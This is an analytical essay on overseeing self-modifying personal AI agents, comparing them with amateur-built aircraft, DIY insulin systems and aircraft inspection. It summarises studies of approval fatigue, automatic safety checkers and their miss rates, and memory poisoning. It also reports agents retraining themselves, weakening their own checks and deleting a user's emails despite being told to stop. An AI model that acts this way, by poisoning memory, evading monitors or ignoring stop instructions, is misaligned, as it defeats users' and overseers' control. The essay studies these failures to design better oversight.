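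Pilots who had accidents in amateur-built aircraft had more general experience than pilots in the other group, with a median of 1,000 flight hours compared with 810. But they had less experience in the type of aircraft involved, with only 61 hours compared with 152. Similarly, an engineer may understand language models without knowing what a user's agent has learned.

This problem may be worse for people who buy an aircraft that someone else built. Of the 227 amateur-built aircraft involved in accidents in 2011, 125 belonged to such buyers. Fourteen accidents happened on a new owner's first flight, compared with ten on the first flight of a newly built aircraft. One buyer in Ohio had owned a Lancair 235 for nearly a year, reportedly without flying it. The aircraft had flown 1,131 hours since its certification in 1990, but on the buyer's first attempt it rolled from side to side just above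 the runway, climbed over a row of hangars and crashed, killing the pilot.

The builder learns how an aircraft behaves by constructing and testing it, but the buyer does not automatically get that knowledge. Some builders never write a proper flight manual. In another aircraft that had an accident, an inspector found no checklist, no posted speed limits and no safe ranges marked on the airspeed indicator. The NTSB recommended that the FAA review the test results and flight manual before lifting the test restrictions, and review the aircraft's documents again when the aircraft changed owners.

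The NTSB concluded that the available data could not show whether buyers were at greater risk than builders. In a survey by the Experimental Aircraft Association, a group for people who build and fly such aircraft, 1,157 owners had bought their aircraft used and 3,107 had built them. If those figures represented all owners, buyers' aircraft would have been about 3.3 times as likely to be in an accident. But the survey was voluntary and the association has many builders among its members, so builders may have been overrepresented. The first-flight figures have a similar weakness, since nobody counted how many first flights of each kind took place without an accident.

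Selection also affects the comparison with factory-built aircraft, because people who choose to build or fly experimental aircraft may accept more risk. New aircraft also have to go through test flights, during which 34 of the 2011 accidents occurred. But the NTSB's choice of comparison group probably overstated the accident rate of factory-built aircraft, so the real gap could be larger. The study shows that a system with broad owner authority had a poor safety record, but it doesn't show how much the authority contributed.

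Someone who takes over a colleague's agent, or imports its memory and skills into Hermes, is in the same position as the aircraft buyer. Even if the files are complete, the new user cannot learn from them why the previous user wrote each instruction or what happened when it was missing.

### Patients who run their own insulin systems

The second group has a better record. Some people with type 1 diabetes, who need regular insulin, use an automated system that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. Patients and volunteers have developed open-source software that turns ordinary sensors and pumps into such systems. The FDA warned against unapproved versions in 2019, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication.

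The best evidence comes from the CREATE trial, which Mercedes Burnside of the University of Otago and colleagues published in September 2022. Medical Xpress' *Automated insulin delivery ups time in target glucose range* (2022) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 48 children and 49 adults at four sites in New Zealand to one of two treatments. Of these, 44 used an open-source automated insulin delivery system and 53 used a pump and a sensor without automation, both for 24 weeks. Most had never used automated delivery before.

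The main measure was the share of time that a person's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) reports that this share rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. The researchers estimated the difference at 14 percentage points, according to Drug Topics' *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery Systems May Lead to Glycemic Control Improvement*. That is about 3 hours and 21 minutes a day, according to OpenAPS, the patient community's own site. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) or diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening result of too little insulin).

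Random assignment dealt with a serious weakness in earlier research. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop, another open-source system. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%. But they had chosen to set up the system, and their blood glucose was already fairly well controlled, with an average HbA1c (a measure of glucose over several months) of 6.8%. People this capable and motivated might do well with many systems.

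CREATE still leaves mostly open which changes users should be allowed to make. Its control group had no automation, so the 14-point difference measures the benefit of automating insulin delivery. It does not show whether a system that patients can modify is safer or more dangerous than a commercial one. The researchers also chose the software, a modified version of an app called AndroidAPS, so participants used a community-built system but did not rewrite it.

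Comparisons with commercial systems provide weaker evidence. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared people aged 19 or younger in British Columbia who had used an open-source or a commercial system for at least six months. Glucose control was similar, but the researchers had not assigned the systems at random, and the six-month requirement would have excluded anyone who gave up sooner because of problems. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) describes another randomised trial, which found results similar to those of commercial systems and no safety concerns, but had only 20 participants and a four-week intervention.

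A trial of this size could also miss rare disasters. The 44 people using the open-source system in CREATE accumulated a total of at most about 20 years of use. They had no severe hypoglycaemia in that time, but by the same rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one episode per seven years of use.

The community sets its own restrictions on inexperienced users. AndroidAPS makes them complete a series of objectives before it unlocks full automation, and they start in a mode that only recommends changes. Limits in the code also cap the insulin that the app can deliver. Users have to build the app from its source code, so those who can program could remove these limits. Most have little reason to, and by leaving the code unchanged they benefit from software that many others have already tested.

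This may help explain why the two groups fared so differently. Insulin users adjust settings within a shared program, so a fault that one person finds can be fixed for everyone, whereas each amateur-built aircraft is to some extent unique. A self-modifying agent starts out like the insulin software and becomes more like the aircraft with every change it makes to itself.

### Sorting five changes to a personal agent

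The aviation list and the change control plan suggest three categories for an agent. Users could make some changes freely, with an entry in a log. Others would have to stay within a plan that the software developer had written and pass its tests. The rest would need a decision from someone with expertise. Five common changes might fall into these categories as follows:

| Change | Starting category | What would call for more scrutiny |
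|---|---|---|
| Storing a preference | Free, for the user or the agent | The note implies permission to do something |
| Editing the agent's rules | Developer's plan and tests | The edit removes a limit or a duty to ask |
| Installing a skill | Developer's plan and tests | The skill needs new access or can update itself |
| Granting payment access | Free for the user up to a set cap, never for the agent | There is no cap, or the access covers a whole bank account |
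| Retraining the weights | Expert decision | Other agents or services share the model |

A preference such as "books aisle seats" can do little harm, is easy to delete and concerns something the user knows best. The false note that Wang and colleagues planted, about an owner who routinely refunded customers, also looked like a preference, but the agent treated it as a reason to send money without asking. Any permission should therefore be a setting that the user changes deliberately, not something the agent can create by writing a note.

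Rule edits are hard to sort into changes of tone, which users could make freely, and changes to an agent's limits, which would be restricted, because a change of tone can also affect the agent's judgement. In Tallam's experiment, an edit to the agent's style also made it less alert to uncertainty, so a change of tone may need a few tests of judgement.

The aviation list offers a precedent for skills. Owners may install a device that narrows the fuel filler opening to keep out the wrong fuel, but only if the manufacturer has included that specific device in the aircraft's approved design and supplied approved instructions. A developer could likewise approve one exact version of a skill for agents with particular permissions. An update to the skill would count as a new change.

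Decisions about payment access depend less on technical expertise. An engineer may know how often an agent makes mistakes, but the user knows whether losing $200 would be an annoyance or mean missing a rent payment. The user should therefore choose the spending cap, perhaps by giving the agent a prepaid card. Once the agent can spend money, though, earlier changes may need review. For example, letting it act without confirmation was less serious when it could only rearrange a calendar.

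Retraining is the change that most clearly needs an expert, and it has the highest governance load in Tallam's illustrative scores. But the formula behind those scores can't replace sorting individual changes, because it rates whole layers and doesn't distinguish a harmless memory from a dangerous one.

### Where sorting breaks down

Several changes that are each permitted can together produce a result no one would have allowed. Suppose a user gives an agent a card with a limit of $50 per purchase, stores a preference not to be asked about small purchases, and installs an approved skill for reordering household supplies. If the skill misreads the stock and places an order every hour, the agent can spend up to $1,200 a day without breaking a rule.

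Checking every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. Twenty permitted changes can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and experts would also have to consider larger groups and the order of the changes. Aviation rules partly avoid this by limiting the total amount of work. For example, repairing three or more adjacent wing ribs is a major repair. An agent's software could also check the result of a change instead of judging the change alone. A rule that the agent may never spend more than $200 a month without asking would catch the faulty orders, whichever combination of changes had caused them.

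Limits like this work well for things a program can count, such as money, messages or deleted files, but less well for judgement. A simple total would not reveal that an agent had become too willing to grant refunds, especially if each refund was small.

Sorting also fails if the agent classifies its own changes. The agent that retrained its own model in Irregular's experiment could truthfully have described the change as a bug fix. An agent that has found a way to finish its task may choose the category that lets it continue, or may not notice that a small repair has wider effects.

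The software could sort changes by what the agent altered rather than by how the agent described them. It can detect replaced weights, an added skill or access to a new account without relying on the model. Changes to text are harder to sort, because "usually books aisle seats" and "usually refunds customers in batches" could be in the same memory file, and a program that checked only the file's name would treat them alike. A second model could judge whether each line gave permission for anything, but an attacker could write the line to mislead that model too.

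The list also needs protection. If the developer stored it in an ordinary file on the user's computer, an agent running without a sandbox could add an item to it.

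## Approval at the moment of change

If a change isn't on the list of changes users may make freely, it needs approval before the agent stores it. The user, an automatic checker supplied by the developer, or the agent itself can decide whether to approve it. Most of the evidence on how well they decide comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concerns actions in general rather than changes to the agent.

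| Who approves | What they have to go on | What they decide | How they tend to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A short description or a line of code, plus what they know about the job | Whether to allow this step | Approve out of habit, or can't tell what the step will do |
| Automatic checker | In Claude Code, the user's messages and the agent's actions | Whether the step is dangerous and whether the user authorised it | Mistakes a vague request for consent, or misses effects hidden in code |
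| Agent | The whole conversation and its own files | Whether to make the change and whether to ask first | Relies on the same beliefs that produced the change |

### How carefully users read approval requests

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users could approve this many too, since most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

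Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

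The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. This is approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

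The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when they have their own files to lose. Not all of the commands were self-modifications, either. A harmful line in an agent's memory can look much more innocent than a command that deletes a folder, so users may be even worse at spotting it. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced that the checker would become the default.

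Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of single prompts. Many of the plan rejections are probably about method rather than danger, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But they suggest that people look harder at a question they can answer. Users can tell whether a plan is what they asked for, even though they may not know what a command does. OpenClaw users who would approve twenty separate skill changes without reading them might therefore pay more attention to a weekly summary of how the agent proposes to change.

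Many users turn off approval prompts for some or all commands. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time. They also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of steps rather than 5%, which Anthropic interprets as a change from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Waiting for visible problems works less well for self-modification, because a bad line in memory may have no visible effect for weeks.

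An agent that learns from its user can make this worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If an agent noted in its memory that its user always approves deletions, it would be treating the user's inattention as a standing instruction.

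### Prompts that show the consequences

Users also have trouble because the prompts tell them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

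Even an accurate description of one step may omit what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

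The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of them malicious:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
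| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of spelling out the consequence is uncertain because the 95% interval for the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the simplest one. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in this study were malicious, and someone whose agent proposes one bad change in a thousand would have much less reason to stay alert.

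A prompt of this kind could state that a proposed skill removes write protection from any folder it publishes, and that the agent learned the skill from a single folder the user owned. That would give the user of the website agent a fair chance of noticing the problem. But the software would have to record where each change came from, and the agent's own account would not be a reliable source.

### What an automatic checker can judge

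Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checker as a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The checker judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

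It does this in two stages. First, a fast filter that leans towards blocking decides whether to flag the action. If it does, the model reasons about the case and makes the final decision. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code at Anthropic, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

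The checker's success also depends on how obvious the danger is. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which the checker missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions.

Adding a person to the checker may seem a natural precaution, but it would have helped very little in Anthropic's study. The company reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The rest of the table follows from the totals:

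| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the checker and the testers stopped 943 commands, so human review raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands the checker missed. They would have refused about 17 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted the others, which suggests that the commands that got past the checker were also harder for people to recognise. A person who saw only the doubtful cases would face fewer prompts and might do better, but the study did not test this.

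Like the user, a checker may have too little information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that deletes old files before rebuilding a program. The command reads a separate file that determines what it deletes, which is only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. A checker that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

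Their alternative runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a separate model a report of what changed. The software keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier version. The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request ran a tool with hidden harmful behaviour. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with Claude Code's own checking method and in 6.9% with the new one. Both methods used an OpenAI model as the judge, so the test compares the two designs and doesn't measure how well Anthropic's deployed checker performs. The report also reduced needless refusals. On otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool, the approving model blocked 61.8% without the report and 1.0% with it.

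A change to an agent's persistent state would be harder to test this way. Adding a sentence to MEMORY.md at first changes only the file, and the harm comes later, when the agent acts on that sentence. Before storing the change, the software would have to try out the changed copy of the agent on some tasks, much like the tests in a developer's change control plan. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial run can miss behaviour that someone has deliberately delayed.

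Claude Code's checker also skips some changes that matter a lot for a self-modifying agent. It blocks attempts to alter the agent's own permission settings, but lets the agent edit other files in the project folder unchecked because programmers can review those edits later. This is reasonable for a coding project, but OpenClaw's own folder holds the agent's personality, instructions and memory, so most self-modification would escape the checker if OpenClaw adopted the same rule there.

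### When the agent approves its own changes

By default, OpenClaw has the same model propose and approve learned skills. The agent has more information than a user reading an approval prompt, since it can see the whole conversation and its own files. But if those files are wrong, they affect both its proposals and its judgement of them.

Wang and colleagues corrupted the persistent state of agents on a working OpenClaw installation and measured how often the agents took harmful actions. The installation was connected to email and payment accounts that the researchers controlled. The 12 scenarios included leaking a medical record and cancelling every customer's subscription. With clean files, agents running on four different models took the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average. After the researchers corrupted one part of the persistent state, the average rose to 64% for identity files,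 68% for skills and 74% for memory.

These figures may understate the danger, because a case counted as safe whenever the agent stopped to ask for confirmation, and many users would probably have said yes.

The researchers then added a rule to AGENTS.md, the agent's instruction file, requiring the agent to show the owner any change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval before writing it. Harmful writes to memory and identity files fell from 87% to 5%, but legitimate ones fell from 100% to about 6%. The rule made the agent more reluctant to change anything without making it better at telling good changes from bad ones. If equal numbers of each were attempted, the agent would have made 87 harmful changes for every 100 legitimate ones before the rule and about 81 after it.

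The test recorded whether the agent had changed the file, so a legitimate update still waiting for approval would have counted as lost. An owner who answered the approval requests could recover many of these updates, but would also have to recognise any requests for harmful changes.

The rule also did not cover skills, and it existed only as text in one of the files it was supposed to protect. An agent can disregard such text. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

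Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with a security skill that contained a checklist for risky actions. When they loaded it at the start of every session, one model's rate of harmful actions fell from 89% to 17.5% with corrupted memory and from 85% to 9.2% with corrupted identity files. When they only installed it, the agent did not load it on its own, and both rates stayed above 70%.

An agent's approval of its own changes gives weak assurance, mainly because the mistake that led it to propose a change can also lead it to approve the change. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful changes. A separate reviewer who misses one in ten would let one through on average. If the agent reviews the changes itself, and it proposed them because of a false belief, it may approve all ten for the same reason, and asking it to check again would add little.

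Lin and colleagues describe another problem, which they call "optimizer-optimizee collapse". An agent that can rewrite its own structure can also change the checking procedure. It could therefore weaken a check that gets in the way of improving its performance, without intending harm. A built-in check can also fail because it doesn't cover the route a change takes. In 40 tests on Hermes, the software's built-in security scanner stopped only one harmful change made through the agent's self-improvement process.

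Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows an agent what its commands have changed and leaves it to undo any damage. The agent undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the 102 still ended in harm. When a separate model decided whether the software would keep the changes, 7.8% ended in harm.

Agents may still be useful as a first filter. In *PerMIT* (2026), a newer design for guarding an agent's memory, four models that checked their own updates wrongly rejected between 9% and 14% of harmless cases. That is far better than losing 94% of them, although the tests differed and the figures don't show how many harmful updates the models accepted. Agents can also ask for help. The Decoder reports that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and 11% of its questions were requests for approval or confirmation. These questions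 can supplement another check but can't replace it, because an agent with a false belief may see no reason to ask.

Software can prevent an agent from removing a check by keeping the relevant settings out of the agent's reach. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot switch off permission checks. If the file includes a setting to do so, the session starts in manual mode.

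### Who has control when a checker decides

An automatic checker has a better record than either the user or the agent, but relying on it gives much of the control back to the developer. Anthropic writes most of the checker's instructions, supplies the model that applies them and can change both for every user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control. A user who can't see why the checker refused a change has no good way to tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

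The developer also makes choices that depend on values as well as expertise. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer false alarms when it added the second stage to its checker. That may suit a programmer who can restore yesterday's files, but someone whose agent can send payments might prefer the stricter filter and accept its 8.5% rate of needless refusals. The settings Anthropic describes don't offer this choice.

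They do offer a set of rules that users can change. Users can say which accounts and services the checker should trust, which kinds of action it should block and which exceptions it should allow. Users can also list actions that it must never approve. In principle, this lets developers use their expertise to judge whether an action is dangerous, while users decide what the agent is for.

Yan's experiment suggests that many people would decide little in advance with such rules. In a session of about 11 minutes, each of 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed each action individually. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules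 in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for those who reviewed each action individually and 53.9% for those who had a model's help. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. They still felt as much in control as the other groups. The model in the third group referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

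Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted an action as unwanted if the original task didn't include it, but a person can decide during the task that a lounge pass is worth $25. In the group asked to approve each action individually, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was a reasonable thing to allow. Participants also had little reason to be strict, because nobody's money or data was at stake.

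Both actions that involved private data were unwanted, so a firm rule of "never" for that category would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. But even a firm rule depends on software to recognise which actions it covers, so the developer still influences what the user's rule means in practice. Yan built a classifier for this purpose and found that it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

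The objection therefore has some merit, but it compares the checker with a degree of control that most users don't exercise. A person who approves nearly every prompt has formal power over each action but little effect on what happens. Such users lose little control by giving those decisions to a checker, provided they keep the decisions that depend on their own circumstances: what the agent is for, whom it may trust, how much it may spend and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Developers should also show users what the checker has refused and why. An outside expert should judge whether the checker works as well as its developer reports.

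The checker also needs the user's knowledge, since Anthropic's own analysis shows that it fails most often on questions of consent. Hossain and colleagues suggest that an automatic system should handle the clear cases, refer the uncertain ones to a person, and state what evidence is missing. For the false note about refunds, the software could ask the owner whether they routinely refund customers in batches. Such questions would have to be rare, though, because an owner who has already answered fifty that day may say yes without reading the next one.

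## Independent inspection and sign-off

Users who can't judge a change to their agent, and don't want to leave that to its developer, could hire someone who can. Owners of private aircraft in the United States have to do this for most work on their aircraft. The manufacturer writes the instructions and the owner decides what the aircraft is for, but licensed mechanics and inspectors do the work and approve it.

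Hiring an expert does not relieve the owner of responsibility. eCFR's *§ 91.403 General* makes the owner or operator "primarily responsible" for keeping an aircraft airworthy, and JustHelicopters, a helicopter industry site, points out that the regulation offers no way to delegate this. According to AviationPros' *FAA Feedback*, courts and the NTSB generally agree that an aircraft is airworthy if it matches its approved design, or a properly altered version of it, and is in a condition for safe operation.

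FAA rules require aircraft mechanics to have general competence and to understand the specific job they are approving. To be rated for both airframes and engines, a mechanic needs 30 months of practical experience or a certificate from an approved school, and must pass written, oral and practical tests. Inspectors need a further authorisation, which requires holding both ratings for at least three years and passing another test. Even a licensed mechanic may not approve a kind of job they have never done, unless they first show that they can do it. They must also understand the manufacturer's current instructions for that job.

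### One repair and the inspection after it

Suppose the engine of a four-seat Cessna runs roughly and a mechanic finds a worn cylinder. The owner agrees to a replacement. The mechanic fits it according to the engine manufacturer's manual, which specifies how tight to make each nut and in what order, then enters the work in the aircraft's maintenance record. The mechanic's signature approves the aircraft to fly again, but it covers only this job and not other parts, such as the brakes. If a repair might have noticeably changed how an aircraft flies, a pilot has to test-fly it without passengers.

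A few months later, the annual inspection is due. Normally nobody may fly the aircraft unless it has passed one in the past twelve months. The inspector removes the access panels, works through a checklist that includes measuring the compression in each cylinder and looking for metal particles in the oil system, and runs the engine. If the aircraft passes, the inspector certifies in the record that it is airworthy. Otherwise the inspector gives the owner a signed list of defects, and any qualified mechanic can fix them and approve the aircraft to fly.

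Under the rules JustHelicopters describes, the owner chooses the inspection programme and a mechanic can't insist on a different one, but the owner can't then dictate how the mechanic does the work. A similar division of authority might suit agents. The user would decide what the agent may do, and the inspector would decide which tests it must pass first.

The record helps the next expert and the next owner. An owner may discard the entry for an ordinary repair after a year, but records of major alterations, parts with a limited life and mandatory repair orders must go with the aircraft when it is sold.

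None of this guarantees that the nuts are tight. The FAA's *Maintenance Related Accidents*, a training presentation based on 467 accident reports, includes an accident involving a Cessna 210 with improperly tightened cylinders. A mechanic had replaced them 100 flight hours earlier, a year or more of flying for many private owners.

### What the accident records show

For *General Aviation Maintenance-Related Accidents* (2002), Goldman, Fiedler and King reviewed 20,884 NTSB accident reports from 1988 to 1997. Maintenance was a cause or factor in 1,474 accidents (7.1%), which killed 504 people. The researchers considered 7.1% a conservative estimate because they would have missed accidents that investigators had filed under another code.

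Boyd and Stolzer (2015), in *Causes and Trends in Maintenance-Related Accidents in FAA-Certified Single Engine Piston Aircraft*, found 4.8% for 1989 to 2013. The lower figure probably doesn't mean maintenance had improved. They left out helicopters, amateur-built aircraft and training flights, and they searched the text of the reports rather than relying on the codes. Within their data, the rate fell from 4.3 maintenance-related accidents per million flight hours in the first five years to 3.7 in the last five, but that difference could easily be chance.

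The FAA's *Engine Maintenance and Performance Monitoring* reports a much higher figure, with engine maintenance errors contributing to 35 of 70 randomly selected accidents. But this figure comes from a discussion of engine failures, and the 70 were probably selected from accidents involving engine failure.

A share of 5% to 7% doesn't show how many accidents inspection prevents, because practically every factory-built aircraft has to be inspected and there is no uninspected group to compare. Boyd and Hinkelbein provide some indirect evidence. They compared aircraft built between 1970 and 1984 with those built since 2000 and found no excess of accidents from malfunctions among the older aircraft, which they credited to inspection and maintenance. That is plausible, though owners may also fly old aircraft more cautiously.

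The studies are more informative about how the system fails. Installation errors were the largest category in Goldman and colleagues' sample, at 20% of the accidents. Most often, someone had attached or connected a part incorrectly, or left it out. Inspections were a cause or factor in 22% of the accidents. Boyd and Stolzer, who used different categories, attributed about 15% to inadequate inspection.

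Boyd and Stolzer could identify who had maintained the aircraft in 280 accidents, and in 252 of them it was a licensed mechanic. Licensed mechanics do most of the maintenance, so this doesn't make them more dangerous than anyone else, but it does mean that expertise gives limited protection against ordinary slips such as a loose nut.

Inspections can also cause faults. A quarter of the accidents in Boyd and Stolzer's sample happened within a month of the annual inspection, three times the share expected if accidents were spread evenly over the year. But owners may fly more in that month, and nobody records the hours flown since inspection for flights that end safely.

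Scarpazza and Hutter (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance*, had no data on how much flying takes place at each point after an inspection, so they estimated it from accidents and serious incidents between 2008 and 2024. They separated events caused only by the aircraft from those caused only by people. If pilots are equally likely to make mistakes at any time after an inspection, the number of events in the second group reflects the amount of flying at each point. Compared with this group, the risk from the aircraft was 33.8% above its baseline in the first hour after an inspection and stayed above it for 31 hours.

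The assumption about pilots is questionable. An owner whose aircraft has been in the workshop for a month may be out of practice, and the resulting pilot errors in the first few hours would make the extra risk from the aircraft look smaller than it is. The increase is also a third of a small number. But it has a credible explanation, since newly fitted parts sometimes fail early and inspectors have to remove and refit healthy parts. General Aviation News' *Post-maintenance peril* (2025) reports the researchers' advice to make a cautious test flight and, if possible, have a second mechanic check the work.

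Inspectors can't catch some faults. *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025) found no decline in the rate of fatal accidents from equipment failure between 1990 and 2019, while the rate from other causes fell. In factory-built aircraft, 67% of these accidents involved the engine, propeller or related systems. Fatigue or corrosion accounted for 60% of those failures, and inadequate maintenance for only 23%. Annual inspections don't examine the parts that failed most often, such as crankshafts and pistons.

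The same study found that equipment failure caused twice as many fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft as their overall number of fatal accidents would predict. These aircraft need annual inspections, as do aircraft with approved designs, so inspection evidently doesn't make up for the lack of an approved design. That is a bad sign for agents that have changed a lot since release.

### Small shops and paying customers

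Airlines must keep inspection separate from other maintenance, and for critical jobs the person who did the work may not inspect it. In general aviation, however, one person with the right authorisations can replace a cylinder and later sign the annual inspection. Boyd and Stolzer note that a method for analysing human error in organisations suits general aviation poorly, because general aviation lacks the supervisors and structure that the method is used to examine.

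Airlines are also far safer. Goldman and colleagues give rates of 8.17 accidents per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation and 0.23 for scheduled airlines over the same ten years, a ratio of about 36. But maintenance can explain little of this difference. If it contributes to 7% of general aviation accidents, eliminating all of those would reduce the ratio only to about 33.

The owner chooses and pays the inspector, so an inspector who is known for being strict may lose customers. A mechanic commenting on the General Aviation News article wrote that an owner's first question is often "what does that cost?" A shop can also have an incentive to find defects, because it may earn money by fixing them. The accident studies don't show how often either incentive affects an inspection. However, the FAA can revoke an inspector's licence for making a fraudulent entry in a record.

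There is little evidence about the safety culture of general aviation mechanics. Goldman and colleagues cite the safety researcher David Marx, who argued in 1997 that aviation maintenance was so punitive that mechanics might hide their errors. They agreed that a reporting system would need to offer some immunity. But Marx was writing about the whole industry, and a mechanic who works alone has no manager to fear, but also no colleague who might notice a mistake.

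Accident reports can't settle this, because most of those in Goldman and colleagues' sample contained no maintenance or inspection history, and Boyd and Stolzer found that reports left out the conditions that lead to errors. An investigator may establish that a nut was loose without finding out whether the mechanic was tired, rushed or working from an old manual. Without a history of changes, it will be just as hard to learn why an inspected agent failed.

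### Audits and certificates for agents

An outside security company, Trail of Bits, audited OpenClaw in 2026 under a programme run with OpenAI. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the programme, in which engineers use AI models to search open-source projects for faults. They found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in the first week. The models also produce plausible false alarms, so people have to check the findings.

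The audit of OpenClaw confirmed 24 vulnerabilities (2 high severity, 16 medium and 6 low), according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own post. Some arose because permissions didn't carry over properly from one step of a request to the next, or because the software checked one thing and then acted on another. The auditors also pointed to long-running tasks, which need to lose access as soon as the user withdraws it. An ordinary user would almost certainly not have found such faults. OpenClaw fixed all those that needed action in releases that anyone can install.

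The audit raises the same question about independence as an aircraft owner's choice of inspector. OpenAI is a partner in the audit programme and also supports the foundation behind OpenClaw, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Trail of Bits publishes only the audit reports its clients clear for release. There is no sign that these arrangements softened the findings, but the users who rely on the audit had no say in who did it or what it covered.

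It is also less clear what counts as a fault. OpenClaw reports that it received 109 security reports labelled critical, of which it published 14 and closed 95 as invalid. Some complained that an agent could run commands, which it is designed to do. To help maintainers judge such reports, the project wrote a document setting out whom the software trusts and what behaviour to expect. This was sensible, but it means that the developer defines the standard for its own product. The standard is also for security, so an agent can meet it and still approve refunds far too readily.

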